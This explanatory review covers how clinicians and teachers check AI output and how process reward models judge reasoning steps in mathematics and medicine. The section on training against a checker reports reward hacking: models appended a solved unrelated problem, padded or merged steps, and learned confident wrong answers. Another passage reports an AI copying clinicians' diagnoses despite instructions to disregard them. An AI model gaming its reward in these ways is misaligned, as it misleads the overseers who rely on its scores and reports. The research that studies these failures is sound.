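Goulas and colleagues interpret the effect of the label as deference, because the list made the fair grade easy to work out. That seems reasonable, although the AI label might also have led some teachers to read the list less carefully. They suggest that teachers deferred because they took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. This explanation is less well supported, because the teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after choosing a grade, and on average they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even when the grade was harsh.

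The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. A school that chooses its most technologically confident teachers to check AI grades shouldn't assume they will be the most sceptical. The researchers are now developing a training course on AI oversight. Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, thinks it should show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to fail, not just give them a general warning that AI can be wrong.

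There is much less evidence from teaching than from medicine. Goulas and colleagues describe their experiment as the first on whether teachers can spot and correct wrong grades labelled as AI-generated, and each teacher judged only one exercise. The AEA RCT Registry entry *Teacher Biases and AI* describes a trial in which some teachers mark a script with systematically harsh guidance from an AI. Neither experiment covers AI-written explanations, and there seem to be no comparable tests with errors planted in worked solutions or tutoring messages. A teacher checking a worked solution has no list of right and wrong answers beside it, so she could fail to notice an error whether or not she tends to defer to the AI. Reviewers' edits, such as those by physicians in Google's g-AMIE study or tutors in its LearnLM trial, do not by themselves show what the reviewers missed.

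People may also notice an error and leave it because fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. A physician has a similar reason to leave an error in a draft if her portal lets her send the draft with one click but makes her rewrite it if it is wrong.

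### Professionals who ignore good advice

Professionals can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians evidently missed much of the help GPT-4 could have given them, but the trial did not establish why.

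Evidence from real clinics is also more reassuring than the experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison covered the notes as a whole and did not count missed errors, so it provides little evidence of how physicians would handle a wrong assessment.

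Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check AI output may explain why AI helps with some tasks and not others. When a program marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot. A physician checking a diagnosis that comes with a fluent argument has to redo much of the reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why physicians could both follow bad advice and pass over good advice. If they can't tell good advice from bad, a general instruction to trust AI less would also lead them to reject some of the good advice.

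### A traffic light for each suggestion

A better remedy would lead physicians to doubt the suggestions that deserve it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026), from the team behind the Pakistani trial, tested one such remedy. The study gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

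The control group saw only the suggestions. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, included to give them a rough idea of how much to trust it in general. The second was an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each suggestion, which the researchers derived by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families. A physician could use the light to decide which cases to examine more closely.

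Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. Since one group received both cues and the other received neither, the trial can't show whether the traffic light would work without the accuracy figure.

The study may also overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's suggestions themselves, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models may make it too, as happened in *Humanity's First Exam*. The light could then turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and give the physician a further reason to accept it. If the light instead marked a correct suggestion as doubtful, it would waste her time and could lead her to reject a good answer.

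### Who should give the first opinion

Another possible remedy is for physicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with its reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Their 70 clinicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its analysis first. In the other, the clinicians answered first and then pasted their answers into the system. The AI could then show where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

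Clinicians averaged 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, which was not a significant difference. Both scores were well above the 75 percent that clinicians achieved with conventional resources such as medical websites. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. Cases took 10 to 12 minutes in either order.

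This trial shows which order worked better with a mostly reliable AI, so it is only limited evidence against making physicians answer first. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians it was helping, so a clinician who deferred to it would usually have gained. To learn which order protects physicians when the AI is wrong, researchers would have to repeat the trial with errors like those in Qazi's trials.

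Some clinicians changed their answers for the worse even when the AI's output contained no planted errors. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases after they saw it and fell in 8 percent.

Clinicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician answered first, compared with 3 percent when the AI answered first. This happened even though the system had instructions to disregard the clinician's answer. A physician may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly copied her diagnosis. A safer design would collect both opinions before either side sees the other's.

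The trial also helps estimate how much of the drop in Qazi's first trial could have come from the absence of correct help. Everett's clinicians scored 7 to 10 points higher with AI assistance. Physicians who lost that much help on half of their cases would score 3 to 5 points lower on average, even if they ignored every wrong suggestion. Scores in Qazi's trial dropped by 14 points. This is a rough comparison because the two trials used different physicians and versions of the AI, but it suggests that the wrong advice itself did harm.

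A physician's first opinion is useful only while she can still form a good one without help. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4 percent of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

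## Models trained to judge each step

A physician can settle on a diagnosis before she sees the AI's, but she can't work out every step of a hundred-step trace herself. Developers have therefore trained models to judge the steps. The best-known kind is the process reward model (PRM), which gives each step a score between 0 and 1. These scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. A PRM can also pick the best of several traces. Almost all the research uses mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check.

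### From a trace to step scores

A developer first needs traces with clear step boundaries. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote their traces to put each step on its own line. People or programs then label each step, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

The PRM is itself a language model. It takes in the problem and the trace up to the end of step i, and its output is a score rᵢ, the estimated probability that step i is correct. Training adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which for a trace of K steps with labels yᵢ is

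L = −Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to K.

Each label is 0 or 1, so only one of the two terms is nonzero for each step. A wrong step with a score of 0.30 adds −ln 0.70, or 0.36, to the loss. With a score of 0.95, it adds −ln 0.05, or 3.00, so the loss is much higher when the model is confidently wrong.

### Combining the scores into a verdict

Suppose a trained PRM gives the four steps of a trace 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, and a trace needs at least 0.5 to pass. The verdict depends on how the developer combines the scores:

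| Rule | Trace score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.25 | Fail |
| Minimum | 0.30 | Fail |
| Mean | 0.78 | Pass |
| Last step | 0.90 | Pass |

The product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct, but it penalises length. A trace of 100 steps that each score 0.99 has a product of 0.37 and fails, although no step looks doubtful. The minimum avoids this problem, but it is the same whether a trace has one doubtful step or ten. The mean is a poor choice for safety, because a trace with 99 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01, which could easily be an invented blood result, still averages 0.98.

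The labelling method determines whether the last score reflects the earlier steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) labelled a step as correct only if every step up to and including it was correct, so the last score covers the whole trace. Lightman's team stopped labelling at the first wrong step, so their PRM was not trained to score the steps after an error. If the third step were wrong, a later score of 0.90 would mean little.

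In published tests, the choice of rule makes little difference. When Lightman and colleagues had their PRM choose among many solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer 78.2 percent of the time using the product and 77.6 percent using the minimum. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues found in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that the last step did slightly better than the product in a similar test. But in these tests the PRM only had to rank solutions against each other. A clinic that checks a single trace against a pass mark needs the score itself to be meaningful, and the choice of rule can determine whether the trace passes.

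### Human labels and the first comparisons

Uesato's team at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Discarding unreliable annotations left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

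Outcome supervision, which trains a model on final answers alone, led to almost as few wrong final answers as training a model to imitate human-written solutions. The error rates were 23.5 and 22.3 percent, respectively. They fell to 16.6 and 14.8 percent when a reward model helped choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

The models differed more in their reasoning. Uesato and colleagues counted how many solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step. The rate was 12.4 percent for the model trained on final answers, even with a reward model choosing among its attempts, and 3.8 percent for a model trained against a PRM. Both figures are rough. The first ranges from 2.1 percent if both raters must object to a step to 22.8 percent if one is enough.

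Outcome labels also carried some information about steps. A reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right gave step scores that matched human step labels better than they matched the outcome labels. A model trained first on human-written solutions and then against such a reward model had a wrong step in 3.4 percent of its solutions with correct final answers, as good as the result with a PRM. The researchers caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

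Lightman's team at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. If each step took 30 seconds to label, the work would have taken about 6,700 hours.

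This time process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. The 78.2 percent result came from 500 problems that the team had kept out of training, with 1,860 candidate solutions for each. An outcome-supervised reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM chose a correct answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

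The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also trained smaller models on the same solutions, using the large PRM instead of people to label the steps. Process supervision again performed better. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier tie arose because Uesato's team had so few step labels. Their own results suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

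PRM800K contains few solutions in which a wrong step leads to a correct answer, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64, and this gap matters for medicine and teaching. To make the best use of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 14 percent of the solutions in the dataset end in the right one. The main test wouldn't show whether a PRM trained on this data misses such steps, because it checked only final answers.

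The PRM also passed some errors that a careful teacher would catch. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a step that gave five ways to swap balls of the same colour. There are ten, because Bob's bag then has two balls of the colour Alice moved, so the answer should be 1/3 instead of 1/6.

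### Labels from continuations

Most schools and hospitals could not pay for 800,000 expert labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a program that needs only the final answer to each problem. The paper defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach that answer.

To label a step, the program cuts the trace off after that step and has a model finish the solution eight times. The "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, so a step with 2 successes out of 8 gets 0.25. The "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the answer, so the same step gets 1. The researchers trained their PRM on hard labels because these were more convenient for a language model.

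The training set contained about 440,000 solutions labelled this way. The method needs no human labellers, but it uses a lot of computing, since a ten-step trace takes 80 continuations. When the resulting process reward model (PRM) chose among 256 solutions by LLaMA2-70B, it picked a correct one for 44.5 percent of MATH problems, compared with 40.4 percent for an outcome-supervised reward model. On the easier GSM8K problems, the scores were closer, at 93.2 and 91.8 percent.

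### Why continuation labels are noisy

A continuation label shows whether a model can still reach the answer after a step, not whether the step is right. A model can correct a wrong step later and still reach the answer, or make a mistake after a correct step.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give an example of each kind of mistake. A PRM trained on continuation labels gave a score of 0.89 to a step that treats 481 as a prime number, although 481 is 13 × 37. It gave only 0.40 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23.

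Hard labels can mark a wrong step as correct when the model recovers from the error. If a model recovers from a certain wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, so the program will probably label the step as correct. A correct step in a very difficult problem might also lead to the answer one time in ten, and it would have the same chance of a good label. Running more continuations measures the success rate more precisely but doesn't distinguish these two cases. When Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K, the two sets of labels agreed on only 61 to 67 percent of steps, and using a larger model to write the continuations did not help.

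A third kind of bad label occurs when an invalid step happens to give the right result. If a trace simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, every competent continuation will reach 1/4, and the step will score 8 out of 8.

Xie's team corrects the labels in two stages. In the first, another model reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step revised the one being labelled. If so, that continuation no longer counts as a success. In the second, they train a PRM, compare its scores with the labels and replace any label that differs from the score by more than a set amount. They then retrain on the new labels and repeat the process with a stricter limit.

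They tested the result on ProcessBench, where a checker has to find the first wrong step in a trace or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty traces in which the checker finds the first error and the share of correct traces it passes, so a checker can't score well by passing everything. The PRM trained on raw continuation labels scored 30.4. The first correction raised this to 44.3 and the second to 57.4.

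Neither stage reliably catches an invalid step that happens to give the right answer. The first would leave the label on the cancelled sixes unchanged, because no later step revises them. The second could correct it only if the PRM had learned from other problems that crossing out digits is invalid.

### Labels from other models, or from none

A model can also judge the steps directly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines such judgements with continuation labels, and the resulting PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench in Xie's comparison. It was also trained on about twelve times as many traces as Xie's own PRM, so its score can't be attributed to the labels alone.

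*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) gives the judging model a worked solution to compare with the trace. In one pass, the model matches each step to the relevant parts of the solution, explains whether the step is right and then labels it. This is 2.3 times as efficient as searching through continuations, measured by the amount of text the models process. The judge can accept a different route to the answer, but the quality of its labels depends on the quality of the worked solution. The gain over outcome supervision was small. With 20 attempts per problem, the PRM chose correctly on 80.0 percent of GSM8K problems and an outcome-supervised model on 79.7 percent.

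A model may judge steps better when it isn't given the known answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times without an answer key and took the majority verdict on each step. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a single check with the known answer. The researchers explain that the answer biased the judge, which marked flawed steps as correct when the final answer was right and sound steps as wrong when the final answer was wrong. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89 percent of the time, and a single check matched 76 percent of the time.

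Voting removes errors that vary from one check to the next, but not mistakes the judge makes every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a model that failed a question tended to fail it on every try.

Gadetsky's team used no labels at all. To test whether a step is the first error, their method inserts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after that step. It scores the option using the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. If the model gives 0.9 to a plus after step 1 and 0.8 to a minus after step 2, a first error at step 2 scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. (The method adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking.) The researchers score several traces together, which makes the judgements more reliable, and train a PRM to prefer the error positions with the highest scores.

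On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, this PRM scored about 13 points higher than the same language model judging one trace at a time. The PRM's knowledge still comes from that language model, so it could repeat the model's medical errors.

### Checkers that write before they score

The PRMs described so far output a score directly. Since 2025, many researchers have built generative PRMs, which write an analysis of the step before scoring it. The score is often the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model states its verdict (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025). A reviewer can read the analysis as well as the score, but a fluent analysis could persuade her to accept a wrong verdict.

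*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained such a checker on as few as 8,000 step labels, and it outperformed score-only PRMs trained on far more. *R-PRM* (2025) takes a similar approach, partly because good step labels are scarce and continuation labels are noisy and take a lot of compute to produce. Both methods still depend on some human labelling. Rizvi's team points out that both used a more capable model to write the example analyses and kept only those that agreed with the human labels in PRM800K.

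Writing an analysis doesn't always raise a PRM's benchmark score. In Rahman's experiments, the PRM that wrote one scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 of the PRM that gave only verdicts. But its verdicts were more useful for training other models. A model trained against them averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.1 percent for a model trained against the other PRM.

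A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose model to judge the steps. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, higher than many specialised PRMs. Current models would probably do much better, so the main advantage of a small PRM may now be its price.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get finer scores from a general model by asking it to rate work on a 20-point scale and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If the model puts 60 percent on 14 and 40 percent on 17, an ordinary judge would report 14, while this method reports 15.2. This helps separate candidates that would otherwise tie, as they did in 27 percent of comparisons on one test of computer tasks. The researchers also repeat the rating and split it into separate criteria.

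The method mainly scores whole trajectories. Kwok and colleagues also apply it step by step to track an agent's progress on its task, and they count the score's tendency to rise over time as a success. But a progress score is closer to a measure of utility than of correctness. The score might keep rising after the agent invents a blood result, if that result brings the agent nearer to a diagnosis.

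### Good at choosing answers, poor at finding errors

PRMs that differ greatly in how well they find errors can be almost equally good at choosing answers. The table below combines ProcessBench scores from Rahman, Xie and Gadetsky with the results of a test in which Gadetsky's team had each PRM choose among eight solutions to the same problems.

| PRM | Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers chosen |
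|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 31.5 | 60.4% |
| Gadetsky's | None | 48.4 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labellers | 56.5 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and a judging model | 73.5 | 60.6% |

A perfect chooser would have reached 69.1 percent, so there was room to do better. Xie's team got a similar result with a different model writing the solutions. Their corrected PRM chose the right answer for 75.9 percent of problems, while choosing the most common of the eight answers was right for 75.8 percent.

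Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely, which is reasonable if it is used to choose an answer. But a doctor with one trace about one patient needs to know which step to doubt, and a teacher needs to know where a worked solution goes wrong. For them the ProcessBench score is more relevant. Even the best PRM in the table found the first error in only about 55 percent of the faulty traces on the two hardest sets of problems, and it wrongly flagged an error in roughly one in six of the correct ones.

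### Training a model against its checker

A checker that works well on ordinary traces may fail once its scores are used to train a model, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including mistakes the checker misses.

Rahman and colleagues report on INTUITOR, a method that uses a simple checker, the model's own confidence, and rewards the model for being certain of its output. The reward rose steadily throughout training. But after about 150 updates, the model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems collapsed, even with 16 attempts at each problem, because it had learned to give wrong answers confidently. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the collapse.

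The researchers also tried rewarding the model for agreeing with itself. It wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer counted as correct. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, but it too collapsed after 150 updates, once the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Rewards from a separately trained PRM lasted longer, but models found ways to exploit them as well:

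- **Adding a solved problem.** After failing the real problem, the model appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM judged the extra problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.
- **Padding the trace.** One reward depended partly on the share of steps marked correct. If 2 steps out of 10 are wrong, splitting the easy ones to make 20 raises that share from 80 to 90 percent and fixes nothing. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training.
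- **Merging the steps.** Another reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps. The model put its whole solution into a single step to collect all the credit at once.

Padding would be especially unwelcome in a clinic, because it gives the human reviewer twice as many steps to read.

Rahman's team stopped the first trick by giving no reward to solutions in the wrong format, such as those with text after the final answer. With that rule, the model trained against the analysis-writing PRM scored 47.4 percent on the six tests, compared with 43.9 percent for a model trained on known answers. So training against a checker can work, at least when researchers also measure accuracy independently and can see when the reward no longer reflects it.

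It is hard to predict how quickly a PRM will fail under this pressure. Gadetsky's team trained two PRMs on the same traces, one with human labels and one without. When used to reward one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the PRM trained with human labels collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. The label-free PRM lasted the whole run with no sign of exploitation, though it failed with a different model. The researchers don't fully know why it was more robust.

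In medicine, a model could learn to make claims that its checker can't verify. If a process reward model (PRM) gives a high score to "creatinine is normal" without access to the patient's results, training a model against that PRM would reward it for adding the sentence to every case.

### When there is no single right answer

Most of these methods use a known answer at some stage. Math-Shepherd and Xie's correction can't label a step without one, and SPARE needs a full worked solution. Lightman's team showed labellers the final answer and used it to choose which solutions they would label, although people could label steps without it. Only ScalePRM's voting and Gadetsky's label-free method use no known answers.

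Some questions in medicine and teaching have a known answer. A pathologist can often confirm a diagnosis, and 16/64 is always 1/4. But many decisions that doctors and teachers make have several good answers, or one that nobody will know for months. Two doctors may reasonably start the same patient on different drugs for high blood pressure. If the answer key lists only one drug, a continuation that ends with the other counts as a failure, and the sound steps before it get low labels. Benny's answer key had the same flaw because it listed 1/2 but not 2/4. For the student who asks whether 1/4 is correct, there is no single right reply to check a tutor's steps against.

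Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A method that needs no answer key has this problem because it replaces the key, which the model being trained can't influence, with a model's judgment.

Rahman's team tested ScalePRM only on mathematics, where each step is meant to be either correct or incorrect. If 16 checks of a treatment decision split nine to seven because both options are defensible, the majority vote would still label the step as correct. The PRM's training labels would not record the disagreement, which may be what the doctor most needs to know. Researchers have also built PRMs for medicine and for agents, but the labels for these have to come from something other than a single final answer, such as clinical evidence or the results of an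 agent's actions.

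## Checking clinical reasoning against medical evidence

Calculation alone settles few clinical claims, though it is enough to show that 481 is not prime (it is divisible by 13). Suppose a trace recommends a clot-dissolving drug for a man whose stroke began five hours ago. To judge this step, a checker needs both the time of onset from his record and the drug's time limit from a treatment guideline (4.5 hours, in an example from Zheng and colleagues).

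Researchers have worked mostly on the second kind of fact, general medical knowledge. Some have built checkers that look up this knowledge. Others use guidelines, or the principles of evidence-based medicine, to train the models that write the reasoning.

### What looking things up adds

A language model learns a lot of medicine in training, but it can reproduce it incorrectly, and its training data won't include a hospital's own protocol or a guideline that changed last month. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it generates an answer.

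Studies of whether retrieval improves clinical answers have had mixed results. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) used 70 questions on guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in the UK. With retrieval, one model's score for keeping to the guideline text rose from 0.348 to 0.995. But *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that conventional retrieval made most models less accurate. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points on a set of published diagnostic cases. Both findings can be true, because an answer can closely follow a document that doesn't help with the case.

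*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* suggests that strong models have already learned most of what is in the usual document collections. Retrieval should help most with recent guidelines, local protocols and the patient's record, which benchmarks rarely include.

*CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about Written Exposure Therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, and found that they still made errors when given the authoritative passages. A checker therefore has to find the relevant evidence and judge whether a step follows from it.

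### Checkers that consult documents

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used retrieval to train a process reward model (PRM). A judge model assesses each reasoning step against retrieved guidelines and medical literature, and the PRM is trained on these verdicts. This avoids the noise in continuation labels, which can undervalue a sound early step such as a good list of possible diagnoses.

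Med-PRM works from a fixed set of documents, so it can't look up an unexpected drug that appears in step 7 of a trace. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with Med-TIV, a verifier released that January. Med-TIV reads a trace, writes an analysis and can search about 24 million snippets from research abstracts and textbooks. It reads the top three results, then searches again or gives its verdict.

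In one example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy. The question is how the responsible drug works. The trace attributes the symptoms to a taxane, a drug that stabilises microtubules (part of the cell's skeleton). Med-TIV identifies cisplatin as the usual treatment for this cancer, searches for its side effects and finds hearing damage among them. Cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA, so Med-TIV rejects the trace. However, Med-TIV had already named cisplatin in its query, so the search confirmed its initial hypothesis.

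The overall results also suggest that search made only a small difference. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, a small model answered 61.0 percent correctly with one attempt per question and 66.4 percent by majority vote over many attempts. Voting only among the attempts that Med-TIV approved raised this to 75.3 percent, compared with 70.0 percent using Med-PRM and the same document collection. But in a separate comparison, a verifier trained without search reached 69.6 percent and one with search 70.5 percent. A second model showed a similar gap of one point. Exam questions mostly test established knowledge, so search might help more with the recent or local questions that MedQA leaves out, although Med-TIV's collection may also lack recent findings and regional guidelines.

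A bigger drawback for a doctor who wants to know which step to doubt is that Med-TIV gives one verdict on the whole trace. Its written analysis may identify the faulty step, but training rewarded only a correct verdict in the right format. The verifier therefore received the same reward for rejecting a flawed trace whether or not it found the real error.

In *MAPLE*, another team (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used Med-PRM to train a model on questions that have no answer key. The model writes many traces for each question, and MAPLE weights each trace by its lowest Med-PRM step score. The answer with the most total weight becomes the provisional answer, and the model earns a reward for every trace that agrees with it. On MedQA, the trained model scored 73.0 percent when Med-PRM also picked its best trace, compared with 69.8 percent for a model trained on unweighted votes. Under plain majority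 voting, it scored 68.3 percent, the same as before training, although it improved on three other tests.

MAPLE uses step scores only to choose the provisional answer. After that, a trace that reaches this answer earns the full reward, even if it includes an invented blood result. This is still outcome supervision, except that the provisional answer replaces a known correct one.

### Rewards for using evidence well

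Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, reward a model for how it handles evidence at each step. They worked with clinicians to turn five principles of evidence-based medicine into yes-or-no criteria:

- **Ask**: state a clear clinical question.
- **Acquire**: find relevant evidence.
- **Appraise**: judge whether the evidence is relevant and supports the claim.
- **Apply**: combine the evidence with the facts of the case.
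- **Assess**: review the reasoning and the decision.

The team began with 26 criteria. A program merged overlapping criteria, rewrote those that seldom applied and removed those that nearly every trace passed or nearly every trace failed, which left 15. A medical expert made the final edits.

The judge model checks the "ask" criterion at the first step, "acquire" when the model being trained searches, "appraise" and "apply" once that model has read some results, and "assess" when it answers. Training then compares each step with others taken in a similar situation, such as a search with other searches made from much the same information. The trained model receives a separate reward for a correct final answer.

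A 4-billion-parameter model with search averaged 52.5 percent across seven medical benchmarks. Training on final answers alone raised the average to 56.5 percent, and adding process rewards for individual steps raised it to 61.2 percent. When the researchers applied the process rewards to the whole trace instead, the average was only 56.8 percent, which is good evidence that rewarding individual steps matters.

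The model's behaviour also improved, though its scores started low. Its score for appraising evidence rose from 26 to 49 percent, and its score for assessing its own work rose from 9 to 19 percent. These criteria describe good practice, but a model can meet them when appraising a source and still misread it. The training also rewarded the kinds of behaviour that the scores measure, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to produce what the judge scores highly.

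*C-MIG* (2026) rewards a model separately for choosing what to retrieve and for refining what it retrieves. Each reward is the resulting increase in the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. Because the rewards measure utility, a misleading passage could earn credit if it raised the probability of the correct diagnosis.

### Several guideline paths to one answer

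A guideline is a natural standard for judging steps because it sets out which findings should lead to which decisions. But guidelines can reach the same decision by different routes. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) gives the example of British and Brazilian guidelines, which use different sequences of questions to reach the same recommendation on when to order a sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A reward based on one sequence would penalise a model that followed the other.

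A valid path can also stop short of the answer, for example by ending with a test or an eligibility criterion when the question asks which treatment to give. Bhatt and Zitnik found that training on annotated guideline paths made a model follow guidelines more closely but answer less accurately. It scored 71.3 for adherence and 64.0 for accuracy, while a model trained on answers alone scored 53.1 for adherence and 78.0 for accuracy.

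Their method, GUIDER, published in October 2026, tries to improve both. During training, the model writes four candidate paths for each case, and a program scores each candidate by how much of the annotated guideline path it covers. The model also attempts the case itself. The process reward P is higher when the path in that attempt resembles the high-scoring candidates. The total reward is

R = A + 0.2 × A × P,

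where A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose P is 0.5 for a path that follows the guideline and 0 for a baseless one. A correct answer then earns 1.1 with the good path and 1.0 with the baseless one. A wrong answer earns nothing with either.

This rule stops a model from collecting rewards for reciting guideline steps that don't answer the question. But it also gives careful reasoning with a mistake in the last line the same reward as nonsense. Training compares four attempts at each case, so if all four answers are wrong, the model gets no signal about which attempt reasoned best. The model is therefore least likely to get feedback on its steps in hard cases, where that feedback could help most. Baseless reasoning that reaches the right answer still gets most of the reward, though the small bonus can matter when all four answers are right, because training rescales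 the differences between their rewards.

GUIDER also gives the most weight to candidates that cover the single annotated path, so a valid alternative that shares little with that path gets little weight. It compares paths by their shared words. "Kidney failure" and "renal impairment" have none in common, while "give thrombolysis" and "do not give thrombolysis" would be treated as identical if the program ignored "do" and "not" as common words. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent statements and suggest comparing meanings instead.

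A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GUIDER scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for adherence on cancer guidelines. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much more general model without this training, scored 70.0 and 67.2. GPT-5.6-Sol did better on a set of realistic clinical questions, scoring 2.8 out of 5 compared with 1.9 for the GUIDER-trained model. GUIDER changed several parts of the training at once, so these results don't show how much the answer rule contributed.

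The trained model answers without looking up a guideline. This makes it convenient to run, but when a guideline changes, the model will keep following the old one until someone retrains it. A clinician could still compare the model's written reasoning with the current guideline.

### How MedPRMBench tests a checker

The papers above mainly report whether their methods improved final answers. MedPRMBench, which includes the invented AFP result, tests whether a checker finds the wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues drew its questions from seven medical question sets and kept those that a small model got wrong at least half the time. Some questions came with reasoning written by experts, and for the rest, language models wrote traces that reached the correct answer.

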